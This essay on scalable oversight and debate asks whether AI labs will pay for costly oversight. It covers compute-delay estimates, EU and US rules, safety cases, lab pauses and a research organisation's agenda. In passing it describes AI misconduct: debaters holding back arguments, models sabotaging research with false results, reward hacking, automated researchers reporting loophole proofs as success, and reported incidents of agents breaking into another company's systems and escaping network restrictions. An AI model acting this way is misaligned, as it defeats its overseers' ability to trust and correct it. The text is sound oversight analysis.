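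Adding oversight at the end of training lets a lab limit its effect on capability, but some researchers think this won't be enough. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Noam Brown (2025) presented Stephen McAleer's argument that alignment has to use techniques that improve with more computing, and that labs should apply them throughout large-scale reinforcement learning. If a lab adds only a little RLHF at the end, the model may learn to behave well in situations that resemble that training and still misbehave elsewhere. The talk doesn't claim that alignment must use exactly as much computing as capability training.

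McAleer proposes training a robust grader against a second model, a generator that looks for outputs that fool the grader. The grader learns to catch these outputs, and the lab would then use it both in the main training run and to monitor the finished model. He distinguishes this adversarial training, which needs correct answers to show when the grader was wrong, from scalable oversight, which has to work without them. The talk's summary gives debate as an example of the scalable oversight he wants in reinforcement learning.

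Brown agrees that a small amount of training at the end isn't enough, but he disagrees with McAleer on two points. McAleer thinks models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning are more goal-directed and pose a different kind of alignment problem, while Brown thinks greater capability worsens familiar problems such as reward hacking without fundamentally changing them. McAleer also expects strong models to outsmart the weaker models that monitor them. Brown considers this a valid concern but thinks weaker monitors might still work because monitoring is easier than doing the task.

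The disagreement over monitors matters for adoption. If weaker monitors are good enough, a lab can keep much of its oversight outside training and avoid a loss of capability. If McAleer is right, oversight has to shape the reward in the main training run, where any loss of capability would be a strong reason not to adopt it.

Labs could well keep a robust grader. It would stop models from earning reward by exploiting its mistakes, which should make them better at the actual task, so a lab has a commercial reason to build one. But as Brown noted, the grader might be robust only on the kinds of tasks where it trained with correct answers, and a lab would be relying on that robustness to carry over to other tasks. Debate is meant for tasks where it may not carry over, and on those tasks a lab also has trouble seeing any benefit.

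### Automated researchers as selection in miniature

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner selected training methods directly for safety. They had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception, harmful answers to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

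Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

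(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that did no good on one benchmark scored zero, however well it did on the others. The program also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's performance in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. This study ranked methods by safety and required only that the model stay useful enough, whereas a lab under commercial pressure might do the reverse.

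The agents found methods to reduce each of the ten failures. The highest-scoring method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods selected on only one benchmark, rather than several, didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions were unequal, because each researcher had up to eight hours but couldn't test and revise an idea, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some human ideas improved safety but scored zero because they failed the capability check.

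The capability check was fairly loose. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, reports that instruction-following got worse under the best method for each of the ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These losses passed the check because the test samples were too small to rule out chance, and only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points could be reliably detected. Customers would probably notice a 10-point loss, so a lab might reject some methods that the study accepted.

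In a test closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best method, which used only about 2,400 training examples, achieved an alignment score of 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The test covered only those ten failures.

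Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks for them already existed, and they contrast them with hard-to-supervise problems such as scalable oversight. They paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4. Automated research could therefore produce many more methods for failures that labs can measure, but do much less for oversight of work that nobody can check.

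Researchers have also tried to make part of the oversight problem measurable. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The researchers had the correct labels but hid them from the agents. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker model, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on the correct labels. On a set of chat comparisons, the agents scored 0.97, while two of the researchers had scored 0.23 after a week of adjusting existing methods.

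The researchers then tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's own judgements well enough, and note that the agents' ideas often exploit features of the particular data and models used to find them.

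## Could laws or agreements make costly oversight affordable?

A lab that spends more on oversight than its rivals risks falling behind them. The sceptics' fourth premise is that nobody outside the labs makes them spend more. If a law or an agreement required every leading lab to do so, none would lose ground to the others by training more carefully. How much a lab needs such a rule depends on how long the extra compute would delay it.

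### From extra compute to months of delay

Suppose oversight multiplies the compute that training takes by m, and a lab's compute grows g-fold each year. The lab can then train only the model that it could have trained without oversight when it had 1/m of its present compute. It had that much

ln(m) / ln(g)

years ago, so this is how far it falls behind. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, doubling the compute costs a lab about 5 months, and multiplying it by ten costs about 17. If growth slowed to threefold a year, the same multiples would cost about 8 and 25 months. The lag doesn't get longer from year to year, provided that m stays the same.

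These figures are an upper bound if oversight affects only one stage of training. If that stage uses a fraction f of the lab's training compute, total training compute rises by a factor of only 1 + f(m − 1).

| Compute for the affected stage (illustrative, fivefold growth) | Stage is all of training | Stage is half | Stage is a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 times as much | 2.9 months | 1.6 months | 10 days |
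| Twice as much | 5.2 months | 3.0 months | 3 weeks |
| Ten times as much | 17 months | 13 months | 4.8 months |

The first row uses the 47% increase from the earlier illustration of a debate in which both debaters and the judge read a whole agent run. A multiple nearer ten would come mainly from slower learning, as in Google DeepMind's debate experiment, and in that case the formula may understate the delay. Training steps run in sequence, so a run with eight times as many steps takes longer even if the lab can afford the hardware.

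A few months is a long delay in this industry. In late 2025 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Doubling the compute for all of its training would therefore put a lab behind models that anyone can download, while doubling it for half would leave the lab roughly level with them. The comparison is rough because Epoch's estimate comes from benchmark scores, which may not reflect weaknesses that customers notice.

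Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the original debate proposal, has described similar gaps. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November that the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By the same formula, a lead of L years can absorb a multiple of g^L. With fivefold annual growth, a three-month lead absorbs a multiple of 1.5, a six-month lead 2.2 and a one-year lead 5. If US labs had a six-month lead over China, a rule that bound only them could therefore double the cost of training and still leave them barely ahead.

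### Slower methods during a pause

Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours in August 2026 that the alignment methods that work may turn out to be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't. He thinks a method two to ten times slower would be hard to use in an all-out race, but labs might be able to use it during a temporary pause. In his view, even a little government pressure to coordinate could be enough to let labs use such methods.

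In the pause he has in mind, labs would move resources from capabilities to safety for at least a few months, shortly before training a very dangerous model. He distinguishes this from a treaty, which would slow development for longer and across several countries, and from defensive work against cyberattacks or biological weapons, which any government can do alone.

A pause of a few months would cover the lower part of his range. Suppose the reinforcement-learning stage normally takes six weeks. A method that is twice as slow adds another six weeks, and one that is ten times as slow adds about a year. A three-month pause therefore leaves time for a method about three times as slow. A method slower than that would fit only if the lab moved hardware over from other projects and the extra hardware could speed up the training. Any method would also have to be ready when the pause began.

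Irving estimates that a slowdown would need agreement from fewer than ten people, including the heads of the labs, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. He thinks it would be hard for one lab to slow down alone, but that doing so might bring the others much closer to agreement. Lab leaders prefer to hear only about joint action, which he calls a very convenient argument for them.

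He would also accept the economic cost. He expects that if labs stopped training new models altogether, businesses would still get enormous growth from the existing ones, because people are still learning how to use them.

A pause could let a lab train one dangerous model carefully, but once it ends, each lab again has to choose between the slow method and the fast one while facing the same rivals. Labs would keep using the slow method only if a rule required it or if it had become cheaper.

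### What the rules require

The main frontier-AI rules in the European Union, California and New York require labs to assess and reduce risks and to document what they did, but none of them prescribes a training method.

The EU's AI Act requires the most detail about training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that frontier models passed some time ago. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer must also document the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise, and any alignment work or fine-tuning, and give regulators this documentation on request. A lab would have trouble meeting that requirement without describing its graders, but the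 Act doesn't specify which graders to use.

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. A lab that signs the safety chapter must write a framework for managing risks, including loss of control over a model. For each model, it reports why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that justification fail. The code gives examples of safety measures, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, and lets the lab choose among them.

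California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for their frontier models and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and assess the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. They have to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to hire any.

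OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. The framework applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. This coverage of internal models is the closest the rules come to the failures that scalable oversight addresses, such as a model learning to get faulty work past its reviewers. The framework handles these failures through risk assessment and mitigation, so a lab could add a monitor and keep its usual graders.

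As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under the version of California's SB 813 that lawmakers considered in 2025, state-approved private bodies would have certified developers, and a certificate would have given a developer some protection in court if its model injured someone. A certifier could in principle have required a particular oversight method, and the legal protection would have given labs a financial reason to adopt it. Under Amodei's proposed federal law, by contrast, companies would stay liable for harm even if they followed all the new rules.

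At the federal level, the government has relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of some frontier models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

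- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment,
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work,
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator,
- a committee of independent board members that receives everyone's reports.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings could produce a shared standard for how labs check their training rewards, but the accord doesn't require one. According to the text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White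 House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law.

Fines under the EU's Act could be large enough to make a lab pay for debate if the law required something like it, but SB 53's penalties are too small. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, far less than the $80 million to $235 million that debate would add to a $1 billion training budget in the earlier illustration. The EU's Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

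### Safety cases as a source of demand

A government could create demand for oversight protocols, without mandating a particular one, by requiring labs to make a safety case. A lab would then need training methods that supported its argument that the model was safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts training as part of development, so a regulator could ask for the argument before a training run as well as before a release.

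The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, published in 2025 while its lead authors worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, shows how debate could support such an argument. It concerns an AI system that does research inside the company that built it and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the system advises staff and can't run code. Another runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

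The developer trains the system by debate and has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When both play that way, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The fourth claim depends on how much damage the system can do before training corrects it. Buhl and colleagues measure this as ρ × k, where ρ is the most damage a single decision can do and k is how long the system runs before retraining. For example, if a false result wastes at most $10,000 of research and the lab retrains after every 200 results, the lab can lose at most $2 million between retrainings. The argument doesn't cover a system that could cause a catastrophe with one decision.

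The first claim has the largest gap, because nobody knows how to rule out a debater holding back strong arguments during training. Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests. In one, the lab stops training one debater, Alice, and keeps training the other, Bob, against it. If Alice's reward barely falls, Alice was probably not holding back.

The second claim relies on prover-estimator debate, which works only for stable arguments and gives no answer for unstable ones. Giving no answer is safe, but the system won't be much use if it does so often. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the case with other evidence, such as tests of the system's behaviour, so that it doesn't depend on any one argument.

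A rule that required safety cases wouldn't necessarily lead a lab to use debate. Other researchers have sketched safety cases in which they argue that a model isn't capable of serious harm, or that monitoring and containment would stop it. A lab under commercial pressure would presumably choose the cheapest argument that its reviewers accept. Debate becomes attractive only when a model is capable enough to do serious harm and might defeat the monitoring and containment. So a safety-case rule might not make labs pay for debate until fairly late, unless the reviewers refused to rely on containment alone.

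In September 2026 OpenAI proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It would like these documents to become full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

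The guidelines cover graders in more detail than any of the laws do. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that labs clean up training tasks that a model can cheat on, adjust graders to penalise cheating, hide the model's reasoning from automated graders, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how labs use a model afterwards. A lab could follow them with a single grader, but it would at least have to check whether that grader was rewarding the wrong things.

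OpenAI also proposed giving several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, a veto over each training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Labs would track where they had used a misaligned model's output, for example to grade other models.

The veto would partly answer the organisational version of the sceptics' argument. The Superalignment team couldn't get the computing power it had been promised, whereas a head of safety with a veto could refuse to approve a run until someone had audited its graders. But everyone who holds a veto would still work for OpenAI, and so would have more to lose by stopping a run than an outside reviewer would.

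By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements slow model releases. Labs had promised similar documents before. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes a commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the lab has reduced them. OpenAI added the idea that labs should need such a document to continue training.

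### What labs have been willing to pay

The clearest evidence for the sceptics is that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It did so in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy fits Christiano's earlier prediction that developers would find it hard to accept such burdens alone.

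Within six months, OpenAI had paused some of its training anyway. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described how the company was tightening its safeguards. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the tighter security took a lot of engineering work and caused significant costs and delays.

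OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models that use tools, including during reinforcement learning, which adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it monitors. In the earlier illustration, a debate in which only Bob reads the whole agent run takes 16% more compute than a single model grader. OpenAI has accepted a continuing overhead about the same size as that of the least compute-intensive form of debate, which makes it harder to argue that labs would reject debate for its extra token use alone. This is weaker evidence that labs would accept debate's other drawbacks, such as slower learning and the engineering needed to train two players.

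In September, a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of the pause as a reason for common standards.

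Anthropic's decision to move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January is stronger evidence that a lab is willing to accept delays for safety, because no incident forced it. The company delayed by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes his explanation). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" and that over 100 employees were moving to safety work.

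The delay formula can convert these pauses into the extra compute that would set a lab back equally far.

| Delay | Length | Equivalent increase in all training compute (fivefold growth) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | 5% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 2 weeks | 6% |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | At least 20% |

The conversion is rough, since a lab can do other useful work while it pauses one kind of training. Still, Anthropic accepted a delay for one model about as long as debate would cause if it added 47% to the reinforcement-learning half of training. But such a delay happens once, while an oversight method adds to the cost of every model. The press accounts also say the money and time went into security, monitoring and alignment work in general, and don't mention debate or amplification.

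Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, and they rose by more than 8% on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise is weak evidence, though, because shares in AI companies had been volatile.

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that market forces can also reward caution. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This could help spread oversight methods if researchers cared which ones a lab used. But candidates can more easily compare published policies than graders, because labs say so little about their graders.

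### Proposals since October

In September, Amodei called for a slower pace. He wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry to manage the pace together, and the United States to seek coordination with China. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. His November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and a link between capabilities and safety measures.

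The speed limit would stop a lab from using a new frontier model to help build the next one for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. The delay formula equates 60 to 90 days with a 30–49% increase in training compute, but the actual setback would probably be smaller because other research could continue. A wait like this would also give a lab time to run slow checks on a model before using it to help train or grade its successor.

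The fifth part is the most relevant to training methods, though none of the five mentions debate. Gupta explains in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that the law could block a lab from training or deploying a more capable model if its safety measures hadn't kept up. If the standard included reliable training rewards, a lab could no longer save time by skipping oversight, because it would have to stop when it reached the limit.

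A few hours later, OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman. It proposes industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. The first limit would focus on whether a lab can reliably monitor its models. That requirement might lead labs to accept the kind of monitorability tax that OpenAI has measured, but it wouldn't directly reward a lab for better graders.

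Congress hasn't adopted either plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Trump has argued that strict rules could slow the United States down while China catches up. Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

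### Free riders

A voluntary agreement gives the largest advantage to the company that breaks it, since its rivals are all moving more slowly. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding models back. This didn't break any agreement, since the accord doesn't limit the pace of releases.

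A national law would remove this problem among the companies it covers, but not between them and foreign labs. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with remote access to data centres. He thinks this would protect the American lead and let US companies be more careful. If export controls lengthened that lead from six months to a year, the multiple US labs could absorb would rise from 2.2 to 5. This assumes that the controls work and that labs spend the extra time on oversight instead of a larger lead.

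Irving accepts that no slowdown will affect every lab equally. He thinks governments would need technical monitoring, plus human audits and inspections for an international treaty, and that everyone would have to tolerate some unfairness. For oversight methods, this might mean accepting that debate training raises one lab's compute use by 30% and another's by only 15%.

Smaller companies have a different complaint about rules for frontier labs. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and keep others out. If required human oversight took the same amount of work at every lab, it could favour the largest ones, because it would take a smaller share of their budgets. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 does for many of its duties.

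### Checking how a lab trains

A government can check whether a lab has released a model much more easily than it can check which grader produced the rewards used in training. A lab could also obey a rule requiring debate without getting the benefit. It might use a weak model as the critic, limit the critic's investigation to a few hundred tokens, or train the critic so little that it rarely finds a flaw. The model defending its work could then win the debate even when the work is faulty.

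Labs have trouble agreeing even on how to measure capability. OpenAI wants to base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Regulators would have at least as much trouble comparing the quality of two labs' debates.

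Embedded evaluators could do more than outside regulators. With an employee's access, they could read the rollouts and verdicts and check whether the model that raised objections was rewarded for finding real flaws. They could also plant errors, like the open sessions in the login change, and count how many the graders missed. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, but the accord doesn't specify how much access an auditor must get.

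### Rules that outlast the method

A law that required a specific training method could force labs to keep using it after researchers found something better. In 2023, process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning, looked both safer and more accurate than rewarding only the result. A law passed then to require it would now conflict with OpenAI's advice to hide the reasoning from graders. Debate is at a similar stage, since researchers are still correcting its theory and disagree about how to train the critic.

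OpenAI asks for standards that allow different technical approaches, which would avoid this problem. A rule could limit how often a lab's training rewards wrong work and let the lab decide how to stay below that limit. For example, a lab might have to show an error rate below 1%, which takes about 300 expert checks that find no mistakes. A lab could keep using a single grader if it passed, but would otherwise have to pay for something better, possibly debate.

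Such a rule wouldn't work for tasks that nobody can assess. For those tasks, a regulator would have to go back to asking which method the lab used and why anyone should trust it.

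## What use is oversight research that no lab trains with?

Research on scalable oversight could make AI safer even if no lab trains a model with a full protocol. Oversight research has several "theories of impact", or ways the work could lead to a better outcome. Researchers might find a problem that also affects the methods labs already use, or show labs which of two methods is safer. They might have a protocol ready for when simple graders fail, give AI systems well-defined alignment problems to solve, or supply parts that labs can use separately. The argument that labs won't pay for debate weakens some of these theories much more than others.

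### Finding problems that other methods share

Research on debate can be useful even if no lab adopts it. A researcher may find a way that debate fails. If the cause is something debate shares with the methods labs use in production, labs have a reason to test those methods too, and then to repair them or slow down.

The best example is the obfuscated argument, a long and complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater can find. Such arguments let dishonest debaters win in Beth Barnes's experiments at OpenAI. Irving, who hired her, told 80,000 Hours that she had found and quickly fixed several other problems with the debates, one after another, before she got stuck on this one.

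Suppose Alice supports a wrong answer with 100 reasonable-looking steps, one of which is false. A judge who thoroughly checks ten random steps will miss the false one 90% of the time. If her opponent Bob vaguely complains that something is wrong, the judge can't just believe him, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that was correct.

Irving thinks the problem goes beyond debate because even a superintelligent model can explain only part of why an answer is right. He says models, like people, often reach an answer by intuition and write down the reasons afterwards. On some questions, a model may be good at producing evidence for the wrong answer but bad at producing the evidence that would refute it. An oversight method that relies on the model's explanations would then reward the wrong answer.

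In amplification, the model might partly detect that the login change is unsafe but be unable to express this in its answer to any subquestion. The verdict then leaves it out, and the next model learns to approve the change. In constitutional AI, a feedback model could easily prefer a faulty version of the change with a long, tidy explanation to a correct version with a thin one. Irving thinks there is a good chance that either method would fail this way, though he doesn't claim it is certain.

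Prover-estimator debate was a response to the problem of obfuscated arguments, though it works only for stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues still list a solution to this problem among the conditions for their safety case.

This theory of impact is weakest when a lab has to act on a problem it hasn't seen. Irving wrote in an online discussion that later experiments on scalable oversight were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. For example, in an experiment with 400 debates and 80% accuracy, chance alone would typically move the result by about two percentage points, so nobody could tell from the overall score if obfuscated arguments had decided 2% of the debates. Irving hopes for more experiments with people and for datasets that deliberately probe the problem. Without them, a lab can reasonably say it has no sign of the problem in its own models.

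### Choosing between methods that labs would use anyway

Labs can use models to supervise other models in a huge number of ways. Irving expects them to choose by trial and error, keeping whatever works on current models. He thinks this could raise capabilities well past human level, but worries that the methods labs settle on won't work for alignment.

Irving illustrates the difference with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. At one stage it seemed superhuman when it played against itself and its earlier versions, but then it lost badly to a human player. The team made a change that fixed the problem. A lab can correct a mistake like this because it can see that the model is weak. Irving imagines a lab that gets its oversight wrong 20% of the time, both for capabilities and for alignment. After a capability failure, the lab would lose one generation of models, while an alignment failure could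 let a model take over the world, and nobody could try again.

Outside researchers could help by finding a simple setting in which one oversight method keeps working as the model becomes more capable than its supervisor and another stops working. They would show the difference with a proof or a small experiment. A lab would then repeat the comparison on its own system and switch to the better method.

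Irving describes a result of roughly this kind. David Africa, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that training models to behave consistently can accidentally make their chains of thought less legible. A separate paper found that lighter training, which only matches statistics between a model's different modes of behaviour, avoided this problem. A lab that already trains for consistency could try the lighter version without running a second player or a panel of judges.

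The sceptics' argument about cost therefore has little force against this theory. The bigger difficulty is that a result from a small model may not hold in a lab's own system. Anthropic's researchers had this problem even inside the company, when a promising idea from their AI agents made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Outsiders also can't see much of how a lab trains its models. Irving expects to be able to tell labs which direction to take, but not to give them a perfectly tuned method.

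### Having a method ready

A lab may want a full protocol at short notice because its simple graders have failed or because a pause has given it time for slower training. If nobody had worked on debate beforehand, the lab would have to invent the rules, find out how they fail, learn to train two players together and find a way to check the judge. If this took two years from scratch but six months from a tested design, a one-year delay would be long enough only if someone had already done the research.

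Google DeepMind's debate experiment is an example of useful preparation. A lab in a hurry could start from the experiment's word limit and reduced learning rate instead of spending months finding them. But those settings suited mathematics problems, so the lab might need different ones for a newer model that writes code.

A protocol can also seem ready in theory before it works in practice. Resolution, the research organisation that Irving cofounded, states in its launch announcement that debate is useless if the safe strategies exist in theory but practical training can't reach them. Guan and Hou's small models failed in roughly this way when they learned to exploit the estimator in prover-estimator debate. A lab may therefore still have most of the work to do after a theorist finishes a proof.

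### Problems and proofs for automated researchers

Some researchers expect AI systems to do most of the remaining alignment work. Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, discussed this prospect as a private citizen in a November 2026 interview. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving AI.

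If that is the plan, today's researchers can state the open problems precisely without fully developing debate themselves. AI systems can then propose protocols and try to prove that they work, and people would choose which results to test and offer to labs. Irving thinks theory is easier to automate than experimental work because a program can check a proof, which gives the AI system a clear reward. Resolution claims in its launch announcement that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which directions are promising.

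A proof can be correct but useless if the researchers chose the wrong definitions. Irving gives an example in his comments on prover-estimator debate. Suppose the theory dropped the condition that Alice must be able to answer every claim she raises. A theorist could then make any argument count as stable by rewriting the problem in an algebraic form that always contains plenty of independent evidence, even though no real debater could supply that evidence. An AI system that searched only for valid proofs might well find such a loophole and report success.

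Resolution recognises the risk. It says choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models don't have the judgement of the best researchers. Its theories will describe simplified settings, so it would still want to test a formal proof by experiment. It also says automated alignment research may not work in time, even if the AI systems involved aren't scheming.

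### Parts that labs can use separately

Labs can also take useful parts from oversight research without adopting a protocol, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. This theory requires the least from labs, because they already use critics, rubrics and model graders, but it is hard to know how much credit the researchers deserve. A company that sells coding models would probably have built a bug-finding critic eventually, even if no one had written about debate. Labs would probably have developed something like RLHF anyway too, since they needed a way to make language models follow instructions.

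Even if the research only brings a component forward by a year, it could help or harm safety. A critic that catches more bugs improves the training reward, but it also gives the lab a more capable model sooner. Labs also tend to leave out the trained opponent, on which the safety argument depends.

### Resolution's portfolio

Resolution is pursuing several of these theories together. Researchers from AISI's Alignment Team and Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, founded it as a non-profit in 2026, at first under the name Sequent. Irving is its chief scientist. He lists six initial research areas:

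- scalable oversight, including debate and amplification,
- complexity theory, which he wants to use to model how weaker and stronger systems relate,
- learning theory, the mathematics of what training produces,
- personas, the groups of related traits that models pick up from human writing,
- agent foundations, which includes the study of systems that reason about themselves,
- philosophy.

Resolution doesn't need all of these to succeed, and it expects partial results in one area to fill gaps in another. For example, learning theory might show when during training a lab can most easily influence a model's behaviour, while scalable oversight helps the lab decide what behaviour to aim for. Learning theory could also help predict which strategies debate training will reach.

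Resolution says in its funding announcement that it has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Of this, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The money will pay for researchers, AI models to assist them, and hardware for small and medium-sized experiments. Resolution rules out large training runs. The whole grant is about a sixth of the cost of the $1 billion training run in the earlier illustrations.

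Resolution therefore has to change what labs do without training a frontier model itself. It hopes to publish comparisons in which one algorithm works and another fails, so that labs will test the better one at full scale. It also wants to work with labs directly, and expects that they will share their most advanced models only if it has good security. If it finds only obstacles, it will publish those. The founders chose not to join a lab partly because outsiders can speak more freely ("We might need to yell", in the words of the launch announcement).

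Irving has since said that Resolution should publish successes and obstacles as it finds them, rather than wait until the end, and value them equally. He points to complexity theory, where some of the most famous results show that whole families of methods can't settle whether P equals NP, a central open problem about which questions computers can solve quickly. Finding an obstacle in alignment might similarly keep a lab from relying on a method that can't work, or give governments a reason to slow development.

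Resolution acknowledges in its launch announcement that no existing theory non-profit has affected how labs train at frontier scale. Time may also be short. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after launch, and Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years. Christiano is more worried, and puts the chance that it arrives within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. If either is right, Resolution may reach its full size when labs have little time left to use its results.

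### The debate with Yudkowsky

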